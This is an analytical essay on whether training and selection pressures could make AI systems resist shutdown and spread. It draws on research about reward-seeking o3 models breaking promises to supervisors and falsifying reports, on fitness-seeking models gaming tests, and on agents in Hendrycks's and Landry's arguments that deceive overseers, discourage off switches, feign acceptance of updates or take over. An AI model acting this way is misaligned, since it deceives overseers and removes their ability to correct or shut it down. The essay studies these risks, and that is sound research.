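Suppose the planner works around interruptions in 2% of its attempts, so the log-odds start at −3.89. If κη is 0.02 and g stays at 0.5, each batch adds 0.01 to the log-odds. The planner will work around interruptions in half its attempts after 389 batches, and in 98% after 778. If the rewards discouraged the behaviour equally strongly, the share would fall to about 0.04% after 389 batches.

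Real training is less regular, but the approach works fairly well. The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. With the same constant and measurements from before training, the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. In principle, engineers could use the same method to check whether a habit of avoiding interruptions was likely to grow.

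A habit that helps with many tasks also spreads faster, because training reinforces it more often. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, with one kind in each batch. If a trick works on only one kind, its odds of being used rise by about 1% once every 100 batches. Starting from 2% of attempts at that task, it needs about 39,000 batches to reach half. If a habit helps on every task, its odds rise by about 1% in every batch. Even if it starts in one attempt in a million, it reaches half of all attempts after about 1,400 batches. This assumes that what the model learns on one task carries over fully to the others, which probably overstates how much carries over.

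*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about models that reason about how to get reward. In its toy model, this reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, as long as the training is diverse enough.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers had mostly argued about these pressures in words, which made the arguments hard to compare or test. The team tested the framework experimentally on several training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments,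 such as seeking reward.

Finishing what one has started also works across many environments, so the same pressure might favour it. But an order to stop is different from other obstacles, and engineers can reward a model for obeying such orders. Suppose that an attempt that ignores an order scores two standard deviations below the alternatives, while persistence on every other task scores half a standard deviation above them. If the model learned to persist without making an exception for orders, training would keep strengthening that habit unless more than a fifth of the tasks contained an order to stop. If the model learned to tell orders from other obstacles, it could become both persistent and obedient. A capable model would probably learn this distinction for the kinds of order it met in training, but it is less clear what it would do with an unfamiliar kind.

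### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a motive that training might create in this way. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to recognize because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves just like a model trying to do what they want.

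The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then leans toward whatever its documents said the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader ahead of OpenAI's leaders.

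The documents had to describe a grader and users who disagreed, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and do it for their sake. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test.

One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In the experiment, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

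The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar result from a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

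Not all reinforcement learning seems to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. The o3 result may therefore depend on the model, the tasks or the amount of training.

### Would a reward-seeker protect itself?

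The promise-breaking result is worrying, but it is only indirect evidence about self-preservation. The model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task, and neither choice would have kept it running longer.

Whether a reward-seeking model protects itself also depends on why it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues count models as reward-seekers whether they value reward for its own sake or seek it to protect something else, for instance to avoid modification, and their method can't distinguish the two. A model that seeks reward to avoid modification is already protecting its goals, but one that values only its score on the present task has no reason to protect itself once it has that score, just as LeCun's coffee robot has none after it has delivered the coffee. Many reward-seekers might therefore let people switch them off between tasks.

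Training might also favour motives that extend beyond the present task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives about as seriously. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, describes this whole family of motives as centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Its present-day examples include models that write expected test answers directly into their code and models that play down problems with their work. A model that cared about remaining the version its company uses would have a reason to avoid replacement for as long as replacement was possible. It might get the same training scores as a model that cared only about the present task, in which case the company couldn't tell from the scores which one it had.

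The December framework doesn't settle this either. It describes how training makes traits more or less common, and a trait such as avoiding shutdown will spread only if it brings reward or accompanies something that does. To apply the framework to self-preservation, researchers would have to measure how often a model avoids interruptions during training and how much reward it gains by doing so. They could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, give only one credit for work it finished before an interruption, and compare how the two respond to an order to stop.

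## How selection favours systems that persist and spread

Selection changes which systems are common in the world, much as reinforcement learning changes which behaviours are common in one model. Engineers decide what reinforcement learning rewards, but selection can happen without anyone making that decision.

Selection requires that the members of a population differ from one another, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds last longer or spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these three conditions, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI. The conditions do not require genes or living things.

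Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer was once dominant, but people stopped using it after it became slow and unstable. Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and turned to a newer browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers don't reproduce, but Edge still inherited features from Chrome because engineers built on what worked.

### Forty data centres

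Suppose a weather service runs 40 data centres, of which 20 are sturdy and 20 are flimsy. Each year 10% of the sturdy ones and 30% of the flimsy ones fail, and the service rebuilds each failed centre to the design of a randomly chosen survivor. After a year, 18 sturdy and 14 flimsy centres are running. On average, 4.5 of the eight rebuilt centres will be sturdy, bringing the average number of sturdy centres to 22.5.

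A simple form of the replicator equation gives the same result:

**new share = old share × w / w̄**

Here w is the average number of centres that each centre of one kind leaves a year later, counting any copies and the centre itself if it is still running, and w̄ is the average over all kinds. In the first year w is 1.125 for sturdy centres and 0.875 for flimsy ones, and w̄ is 1, so the sturdy share rises from 50% to 56.25%. After ten years about 37 of the forty centres would be sturdy.

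No centre has become sturdier in the process. Selection explains why most of the centres standing in year ten are hard to break, but it doesn't predict that any particular centre will start protecting itself. Selection also slows as one design spreads, and once all forty centres have that design, nothing more changes until a new one appears.

The Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, adds the changes that occur while a feature is being passed on:

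**change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄**

The trait z could be 1 for a sturdy centre and 0 for a flimsy one. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if centres with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. E means the average over all centres, and Δz is the difference in z between a centre and its successors. If successors are always faithful copies, the second term is zero. The first term is 0.0625, the same rise of 6.25 percentage points as before.

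Now suppose that after each round of rebuilding, technicians fit cheaper parts in a tenth of the sturdy centres, which makes them flimsy. The second term is then −0.05625, so the sturdy share rises by only 0.6 percentage points in the first year and eventually levels off at 55%, even though sturdy centres still fail only a third as often as flimsy ones. Lasting much better is therefore not enough for a design to take over if something keeps changing it back.

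Lasting and copying are also interchangeable in the equations. Selection favours whatever leaves more successors, and self-preservation is only one way to do that. Suppose one design loses 5% of its centres a year and people build just enough new ones to replace them. Another loses half its centres a year, but is so popular that people build six new ones for every ten it had. The second design grows by 10% a year while the first stays level, so the less durable design spreads. A line of AI models could also do very well even if every version accepted retirement calmly, as long as people kept building successors like it.

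### Rutt's 10,000 systems

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt and Landry discussed the first living cells. Rutt was sure that plenty of them could not reproduce, and Landry pointed out that those cells are no longer here. Rutt then checked his understanding of Landry's argument with a thought experiment. He imagined 10,000 AI systems approaching general intelligence in 2050, only a few of which had a tendency to grow. Rutt suggested that those few would totally dominate by 2100, and Landry agreed.

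Rutt gave no growth rates, but the result depends heavily on them. Suppose 100 of the systems multiply and the other 9,900 stay constant:

| Yearly growth | Removed by owners each year | Multiplying systems after 50 years | Share of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 11,700 | 54% |
| 20% | None | 910,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 4,700 | 32% |

At 10% growth a year, the multiplying kind makes up only a bare majority after fifty years. If owners also remove 10% of that kind each year, it slowly dies out, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. To make a kind that grows at a rate g die out, owners have to remove more than g/(1 + g) of it in the same period. That is about 9% a year for systems that grow by 10% a year, and 17% for those that grow by 20%. If a program could double every day, its owners would have to find and delete more than half the copies every day.

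*The Control Problem* points out that removal also leaves behind the variants that are hardest to detect. Suppose five of the 100 multiplying systems are so inconspicuous that owners remove only 2% of them a year instead of 10%. With 10% annual growth, those five become about 214 after fifty years, while the other 95 shrink to about 57. The total nearly triples, even though removal worked against most of the original systems.

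One kind of system can gain a large share of the total without reducing the number of the other kind. In the table, the 9,900 constant systems are still running in 2100, even when they make up only 1% of the total. Their number would fall only if the two kinds competed for something scarce. If the world had enough electricity for just 10,000 systems, and each kind kept the share it has at 20% growth, only about 108 of the original 9,900 would be left.

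### What competition might favour

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, expects that competition to come from companies and armed forces. He thinks they will hand more and more decisions to AI agents, which are cheaper and faster than people, and will copy whichever agents do best. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to achieve more for its owner, and rivals will copy it.

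Hendrycks thinks agents that deceive people, gain influence and avoid deactivation will spread in the same way. An agent might convince its overseers that an easily accessible off switch makes it less reliable. It might also become so involved in power grids or financial systems that switching it off would cause great disruption.

He calls such agents selfish because their behaviour helps their own information to spread, often at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without any plan or ill will. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the next host.

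Hendrycks calls the result "fitness convergence", in contrast to instrumental convergence. Under instrumental convergence, a planner whose only goal is to make paperclips might try to take over the world. Hendrycks thinks such a planner would do badly among AIs that didn't spend their resources on a senseless obsession. Selection among many agents would therefore remove some of the extreme behaviour that people fear from a lone planner, but it would encourage more ordinary kinds of ruthlessness.

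Even the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of Hendrycks, takes the argument from selection more seriously than the one from instrumental convergence. His Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says that selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. It argues that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

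The basic conditions for natural selection do not determine which traits will spread, though Hendrycks says that once they hold, selection is certain to occur and only its intensity is in question. If the weather service rebuilt failed centres using only designs that had shut down promptly in a test, all three conditions would still hold, and nearly every centre would soon have a design that shuts down promptly.

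### Wolves, dogs and feral machines

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, develop this objection by comparing AI to domesticated animals. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as the evolution of wolves does. They argue that Hendrycks's worrying predictions rely on a narrower idea of selection, in which nobody with foresight is choosing.

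Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. At one extreme, offspring inherit small accidental changes from their parents alone, and individuals with more useful features leave more offspring. AI development is far from that extreme. Engineers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from competitors' models as well as their own earlier ones, and have some idea of what the changes will do. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself.

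The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. Most house cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since they choose their own mates. AI models are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release. They can still be dangerous, because people can select for harmful traits. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its skill at killing.

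Hendrycks could reply that owners don't always get the traits they try to select. He notes that a product can spread by only appearing useful. Suppose one forecasting model makes ten serious errors a month and reports all of them, while another makes twelve and reports eight. A weather service that relies on these reports will copy the second model, so it selects for concealment even though it controls every copy and wants accurate, honest forecasts.

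Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI might hide selfish aims if it understood how people were selecting it. They object that this explanation of selfishness seems circular, because the AI would need selfish aims already in order to hide them. For selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, each generation of AI would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich have seen no compelling reason to expect that.

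The forecasting example avoids the circularity because the second model can report too few errors without having any aims. But it shows only that careless selection can spread a particular fault. The weather service could discover that fault by checking the forecasts against the weather, whereas owners would find it much harder to check whether a system would resist shutdown in an emergency that had never happened.

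Competition also doesn't have to favour dangerous systems. Hendrycks himself cites commercial flying in the United States, where fatalities fell by 95% in two decades even though airlines compete for passengers. A regulator has to approve each aircraft before it enters service, so an unsafe design is unlikely to spread even if it is cheap.

Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computers and money. Owners who control all copying can keep the growth rate at zero. Once systems copy themselves, owners can prevent growth only by removing them at least as fast as they multiply. Boudry and Friederich add that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. The outcome would then depend on the systems' goals, so the questions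 about planning would apply again.

### Selection among the parts of one machine

In substrate-needs convergence, Landry's larger thesis, selection can happen within a single AI system, without competition between separate systems. *The Control Problem*, which Remmelt Ellen wrote in 2023 with Landry as mentor, treats a self-sufficient system as a population of parts. The population keeps changing because the system's hardware wears out and its software learns. Parts become more common if their effects happen to help them stay in place or lead to more parts like them.

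Ellen contrasts substrate-needs convergence with instrumental convergence, which comes from a system's own planning. Substrate-needs convergence comes from selection, which acts on all the parts from outside their programming, according to what they need to exist. No part has to represent these needs or aim at them.

Suppose the weather service's data centre has become self-sufficient, with its own mines and factories, and consists of 1,000 sections that each order their own spare parts. Because of a quirk in what they have learned, ten sections order slightly more than they need. Each month, 4% of those sections break down, compared with 5% of the others. The system restarts each broken section with settings copied from a working one. After about 37 years, half the sections would be ordering too much. The mines and factories would have grown to supply them, although the planner in charge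 had never decided to expand and its only goal was still to produce forecasts.

Nothing in the system would have an obvious reason to correct this habit, because it makes the sections more reliable. Ellen makes a similar point with toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that a cat eats them and becomes infected too. The parasite harms the rat, but a self-spreading change in a machine could benefit the rest of it, and the machine would then tend to keep the change.

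Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the whole thesis in nine steps, without taking a position on whether it is true:

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent system cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects will make parts of the system act in more growth-oriented ways than it intended.
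4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently gradually replace the rest.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
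9. The system therefore keeps expanding until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever goals its makers gave it.

Ellen and several commenters regard the claim about control as the main crux, and it needs to be examined separately. But the steps about selection are open to objections even if control is limited.

Landry and Ellen make much stronger claims than Hendrycks, and about a much more distant system. Hendrycks writes about AI agents in a human economy, thinks the danger is likely but not certain, and proposes ways to reduce it. Landry and Ellen argue that self-sufficient machinery is certain to kill everyone eventually, and that the only way to prevent this is never to build it.

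### Could accurate copying stop it?

Selection needs variation, but computers can copy data very accurately. Suppose a disk has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting any given bit. If the system keeps three copies on separate disks and uses the majority value, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two disks corrupt it. The probability of this is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of up to one error per ten billion letters when animal and plant cells copy DNA. A data centre could therefore preserve its original code far more accurately than an animal preserves its genes.

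Ellen agrees that error correction works well for individual bits but argues that variation has other sources. A system changes its own code when it learns and ends up with slightly different hardware when it repairs itself. Unchanged code can also have new effects when it runs on different machines or in different surroundings.

This answer holds for a system that has to keep learning, as a self-sufficient system probably would. In the example, the ten sections had learned to order too much, and perfect copying would only have helped that habit spread. But a system could let each section learn some things, such as how to predict the weather, while loading the rules for ordering parts from a single protected master copy. Any section that over-ordered would return to the standard rule at its next restart, and half of the faulty sections would be corrected within 17 months.

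The difficulty would return if the system updated the master copy by adopting the settings of its most reliable sections. Although this is a sensible way to improve, it is also a form of selection. To avoid the difficulty, the system would have to identify which improvements came with unwanted growth.

Chance also removes many new variants before selection can have much effect. If only one section had started to over-order, the habit would have had about one chance in five of spreading lastingly, because that section and the few that copied it could all have broken down before the habit became common. A low error rate can therefore delay the process considerably, but it can't prevent it forever if new errors keep arising.

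### What if there is only one system?

Petillo argues that the thesis doesn't depend on how many AIs there are, because the competition is between parts. On this view, even a single AI that controlled everything and had no competitors would be subject to selection. Cancer similarly begins when some of a person's cells multiply at the expense of the rest.

The comparison with cancer also suggests that a system might suppress its growth-oriented parts, because the immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous. An intelligent system might do this better, since it could inspect and redesign its parts. Petillo suggests that it might also do worse, because it would be larger and more complex, and because growth-oriented parts might help the whole system survive. He leaves open which is more likely. Unlike cancer, which usually dies with its host, parts that helped a machine survive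 could keep spreading for as long as the machine lasted.

One commenter on Petillo's post suggests that if people can work out that an AI would eventually become dangerous, a superintelligent AI that cared about people could too, and could shut itself down in time. Petillo replies that this might be feasible for an AI still confined to a laboratory, but that one that had spread around the world might make matters worse by shutting down, because any parts that were hard to switch off would survive and take over. Ellen adds that parts of the system could have lost the ability to carry out a general shutdown before it discovered the danger.

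These answers show that a late shutdown could fail, but they don't show that an early one would. A caring AI that expected this problem would have good reason to act before it became self-sufficient, while people could still help.

### How much can selection build?

Selection can change the mix of existing designs much more easily than it can produce a new and complicated one. A complicated design requires a long series of improvements, each copied accurately enough for the next to build on it. According to an argument Ellen traces to *The Simple Math of Evolution*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, selection is too slow and too local to compete with an intelligent system's deliberate engineering.

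The number of generations matters more than the number of years. If a company releases a new model every year, thirty years allow thirty generations. A design with a 10% advantage per generation would multiply its odds by 17 in that time and grow from 1% of the population to about 15%. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become far shorter, perhaps minutes long, so that millions could pass in one human lifetime.

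Ellen's essay reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. If the hardware lasted five years, 500 years would be 100 generations. In that time, an existing part with a 10% advantage per generation could go from 1% of the population to more than 99%. But 100 generations seems far too few for blind selection to invent a chip factory.

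Ellen replies that it wouldn't have to. The first living things started from almost nothing, but machine parts would start with factories, learned skills and software that people had already made. Selection would only have to adapt these to new uses, as it adapted feathers, which had first evolved for other reasons, to flight. This is probably the best answer to Yudkowsky's objection, though it works only for changes that take a small adjustment, such as over-ordering spare parts. Defeating a planner that is looking for over-ordering might take a larger one.

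Another commenter suspects that any proof of the thesis relies on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denies that the arguments he summarizes assume this. *The Control Problem* says that "long term" means infinite time in theory, but decades to centuries in practice. The timescale matters because an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year is certain to happen eventually, but has only a 0.05% chance of happening within 500 years. Landry's argument would need rates of variation and selection to support his estimate, and none of these accounts provides them.

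### Would the machines destroy life?

The last steps of the argument concern how growing machinery would affect everything else. *The Control Problem* gives the example of silicon, which factories must heat above 1,400 °C to melt, while finished chips run best in extreme cold. People always need to stay near room temperature. In a second interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry argues that any choice machines make in their own favour is therefore hostile to life.

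This is true of the inside of a furnace, but factories already melt silicon without heating the towns around them. Rutt estimated that the world's chip factories would probably fit in less than 100 square miles and its data centres in about 1,000. He pointed out that farming has done far more damage to other species. Landry answered that pollution spreads well beyond the factory, and that Rutt also had to count mines and chemical plants.

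Rutt's figures are reassuring only if growth is slow or stops. An area of 1,100 square miles that grew by 10% a year would cover all the land on Earth in about 114 years. At 2% a year, it would take nearly 550 years. Landry also claimed that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's in less than 400 years. At 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold each century, it would actually take more than 900 years. But after 400 years the waste heat would already exceed the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which would be enough to kill people. Rutt answered that exponential growth always stops somewhere. Landry's argument depends on it stopping at a level that machines can tolerate but living things cannot.

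In *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of a longer work by Landry, Yen considers whether a barrier could keep people and machines apart. Yen argues that people would be too weak to maintain it, so the machines would have to. People would have nothing to offer in return, because machines would do physical and intellectual work better and would have no use for human reproduction. A single gap in the barrier could let in machines that multiplied until no life was left.

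A commenter on that summary replies that this only restates the ordinary alignment problem. Machines would have no instrumental reason to protect people, but they might do so as a final goal if their makers had given them that goal, just as people look after elderly relatives without expecting to be paid. Landry answers that alignment depends in the long run on a shared metabolism, so two kinds of beings that live on different materials and energy will gradually diverge. But that is the conclusion of the selection argument, so it can't also be independent support for it.

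Mitchell, a commenter on *The Control Problem*, suggests that machines could leave, since they have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Even if most machines left, some would stay and multiply here. For example, if 9,990 out of 10,000 machines left and the remaining ten multiplied by 10% a year, there would be about 138,000 here after a century, assuming the machines that left did nothing to stop them.

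Mitchell also suggests symbiosis, which has happened before in evolution, but Ellen doubts that people could offer self-sufficient machines enough in return. The premise about incompatible needs matters here. When Petillo asked whether the thesis would apply to bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI, Ellen said it would apply only partly or not at all, unless the creatures moved their minds onto machines.

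Mitchell's most interesting example is that many people in India could eat cows but don't, because their religion forbids it. This custom has lasted even though beef is nutritious, and a machine civilization might likewise have a lasting culture of leaving the Earth alone. Ellen replies that people and cows need much the same surroundings, that some people in India do slaughter cows, and that machines would need almost perfect restraint because a few exceptions could multiply. He also says that Hinduism, at about 4,000 years old, is too young for us to learn much from it about evolution.

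The point about exceptions is strong, but the point about time is weaker than it looks. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, while Landry's 500 years would be only about 100 generations of machines that last five years each. If the number of generations is what matters, the custom has already held longer than the machines' restraint would need to. The comparison would favour Ellen if the parts that mattered were programs that could copy themselves every day.

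## Whether inside and outside pressures lead to the same result

Landry said on The Jim Rutt Show that the overall dynamics are the same whether machinery keeps itself going directly or through people and corporations. For example, a data centre would get the same new fan bearings whether a planner ordered them because its goal is to get forecasts out or a technician brought them because the weather service is paying.

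The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Anything physical needs maintenance to last.
2. Either the system does this maintenance or someone else does.
3. Whoever does it prefers parts that last longer and do more.
4. Designs with such parts stay in use, and other designs disappear.
5. So designs move toward lasting and growing, whoever does the maintenance.

Landry describes the end of this process as a fixed point. Suppose engineers replace the centre's fans many times, and each new model lasts five years plus half the lifespan of the old one. A six-year fan is followed by an eight-year fan, then a nine-year fan. The lifespans approach ten years, which is the fixed point because half of ten plus five is ten. If the first fan lasts twenty years, the lifespans fall towards ten.

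Now suppose a purchasing manager picks replacement fans whose lifespan is half that of the old ones, plus two years. A six-year fan is replaced by a five-year fan, then by one that lasts four and a half years, and the lifespans approach a fixed point of four years. Both processes settle down, but this one makes the fans wear out sooner, while the other makes them last longer. Landry's conclusion therefore holds only if both processes have fixed points and the planner and the owners want similar enough things for those points to match.

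### Do owners want parts that last?

Owners usually want low costs, and durable parts are only one way to get them. *Physical assets replacement* (2012) defines a machine's economic life as the period of use that minimizes its yearly cost, counting capital and maintenance. Good maintenance can keep equipment running much longer, as with vintage cars, but the owner has to pay more.

Suppose a server costs $12,000 and has no resale value. Maintenance costs $1,000 in the first year and rises by $1,500 each year after. The weather service pays an average of $13,000 a year if it keeps each server for one year, and $6,250 if it keeps each for four years, which is the minimum. Keeping one server for the full thirty years would cost an average of $23,150 a year. The weather service would therefore scrap its servers after four years, even if a crew could keep them running for thirty.

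Landry's engineers choose durable parts because they are tired of constant upkeep, so their choice depends on how hard the upkeep is. Suppose a $20 fan lasts two years and an $80 fan lasts six. The durable fan is cheaper per year only if each replacement costs more than $10 in labour. If a robot arm can swap a fan for $5, the cheap fans cost $12.50 a year and the durable ones about $14.17. A planner trying to save the centre's money would then choose the cheap fans, as would an owner. Easier repair makes disposable parts more attractive, so a machine could become better at maintaining itself while its parts became flimsier.

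Many products seem to have become less durable. *Stop Premature Obsolescence* (Luzzati, Proctor and D'Alessandro, 2026) argues that shorter product lifespans have offset large gains from technology, which helps to explain why people don't work the 15-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted about a century ago. *Capital growth since the 19th century* (2026) takes a kinder view of business, arguing that sellers gain by replacing old technology as it wears out but lose by making it obsolete early, because buyers then have less money to invest. Even in this account, though, sellers benefit from old equipment wearing out on schedule rather than lasting longer.

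The preference for parts that do more is easier to defend, at least for computers, where a newer part often does more for the same price.

### Models don't wear out

The maintenance step doesn't apply to AI models the way it does to fans. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that a model's weights don't deteriorate, so any value the model loses over time comes from obsolescence, which depends largely on how fast rival versions improve. A model can lose its customers even if it still works as well as it did at release.

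Engineers have to copy the weights to new disks now and then, but making an exact copy gives them no reason to redesign the model. The pressure to improve comes from competition, and companies usually respond by replacing the model.

Longer-lasting designs don't always win in nature either. Standard theories of ageing hold that natural selection favours a shorter life only if the individual gains something in return, such as more offspring. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, found that selection can favour a shorter life even without such a gain when organisms are spread out in space and can exhaust the resources around them. An organism that lives too long may use up resources that its descendants nearby will need.

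Data centres could face a similar problem in a valley with only enough electricity for one. A centre that lasted sixty years would keep out any successor until it closed. If each centre lasted ten years, the weather service could improve the design five times in those sixty years.

### Preserving a line by ending its members

Animals preserve some of their cells much better than others. Only germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, pass their DNA to the next generation. According to *Selectively advantageous instability in biotic and pre-biotic systems*, the germ line is essentially immortal as long as the species survives. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* recounts the biologist Thomas Kirkwood's argument that copying DNA just as accurately in the rest of the body might be "a luxury our genes do better to forego". The energy this would take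 may be better used for growth and reproduction.

Some cells destroy themselves. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) describes this programmed cell death as benefiting the whole organism at the expense of individual cells.

Engineers improve a product line in much the same way, by shutting down its old versions. Suppose a weather service replaces its forecasting model every three years, and each version is twice as capable as the one before. Over thirty years there are nine replacements, and the last version is 512 times as capable as the original. If every version preserved itself by delaying its replacement for two years, the line's capability would grow much more slowly. There would be only five replacements, and the last version would be 32 times as capable as the original.

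Whether the inside and outside routes agree therefore depends on what each would preserve:

| What might last | An owner who wants forecasts | A planner that wants forecasts to go out | A planner that wants to issue them itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Until a better one is ready | Until an equally good one is ready | As long as possible |
| The model | Perhaps as a stored file | Until a better forecaster has the same goal | As long as possible |
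| The line | While it pays | If later versions keep the goal | Only if it counts later versions as itself |
| The industry that makes the parts | By buying from it | While the centre needs parts | While the centre needs parts |
| The goal | May change it | Protects it | Protects it |

The owner and the planner that wants forecasts to go out disagree mainly about the goal. Suppose that in year twelve the weather service switches from forecasts to tide tables. It can keep the building, the servers and the technicians, and change only the software. An auditor would find that almost everything had survived, but the service would no longer issue forecasts, the only thing the planner was trying to protect.

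Landry's claim is most plausible for lines and industries. In the interview he predicts that the total volume of technology on the planet will keep rising, which could happen even if every machine had a short life. But if the claim is about lines and industries, it gives no reason to expect any particular machine to resist its replacement.

### How the routes differ

A planner can respond to a threat as soon as it finds a suitable action. The weather service might have to wait for next year's budget, and selection needs generations of designs. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an excerpt from Ellen's longer essay, argues that Landry's estimate of less than 500 years would still be very fast for evolution. Factories could reproduce hardware in days to months, while people take decades to produce a new generation.

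A planner can also prepare for something that has never happened. If its model includes floods, it can build a second centre before the first flood, whereas selection can favour waterproof designs only after a flood has ruined some of the others. Owners can plan ahead too, though perhaps no further than their contracts run. But selection also responds to threats nobody has thought of. Ellen points out that engineers designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but that a camera can't clean or heal itself.

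To find out which route is at work, one would have to change one pressure while keeping the other the same. The weather service could tell the system that the site will close but keep paying for its upkeep. If the system then starts making backup copies of itself, the pressure is probably coming from inside. Alternatively, the weather service could stop sending parts, and if the system does nothing about it, the pressure was probably coming from outside.

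A system's long service record doesn't show whether it has an urge to survive. Plane passengers buy tickets only to get somewhere. The article *instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who wrongly concludes that they must all enjoy buying tickets, since nobody boards without one. Similarly, a planner can order spare parts to reach its goal, without any separate urge to survive.

Inside and outside pressures also differ in who could stop them. The weather service can end the outside pressure on its own centre by no longer paying, but it can't do this for a whole industry. Landry and Rutt both worry about multipolar traps, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Rutt thinks that even if companies held back, the threat of war would force states to keep racing. If the pressure comes from inside, the system may also foresee its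 owner's decision to stop it and try to prevent that.

### Three systems

Suppose the data centre runs on fixed scripts and has no goals. Its owners could replace every part over thirty years and add servers whenever demand rose, and the centre might seem to be trying to survive. But if the owners lost interest, nothing in the centre would act to keep it running, and its servers would soon fail. Landry is right about the direction of change in this case, but only while somebody pays for the upkeep and new servers.

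The pressures can also oppose each other. Suppose a company sells planning agents to customers who dislike any agent that resists updates. An agent that wants to survive has a 70% chance of still being in use a year later if it openly resists updates, and a 95% chance if it accepts them. So it accepts them, and customers can't tell it from an agent that doesn't care about surviving.

Cooperating is also risky for the agent, because an update might remove its wish to survive. If each yearly update has a 10% chance of doing this, the wish has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Market pressure would probably prevail eventually, but the agent's behaviour could change suddenly before then. For example, if the company announced that it would retire the agent whatever it did, resisting might be the agent's only chance of surviving.

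Both pressures can also act in the same direction, as they would on a forecasting planner that makes money for its owner. If the planner misses one dangerous fault in ten, and the owner's engineers independently miss one in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. The centre would then be more reliable than either the planner or the engineers could make it alone.

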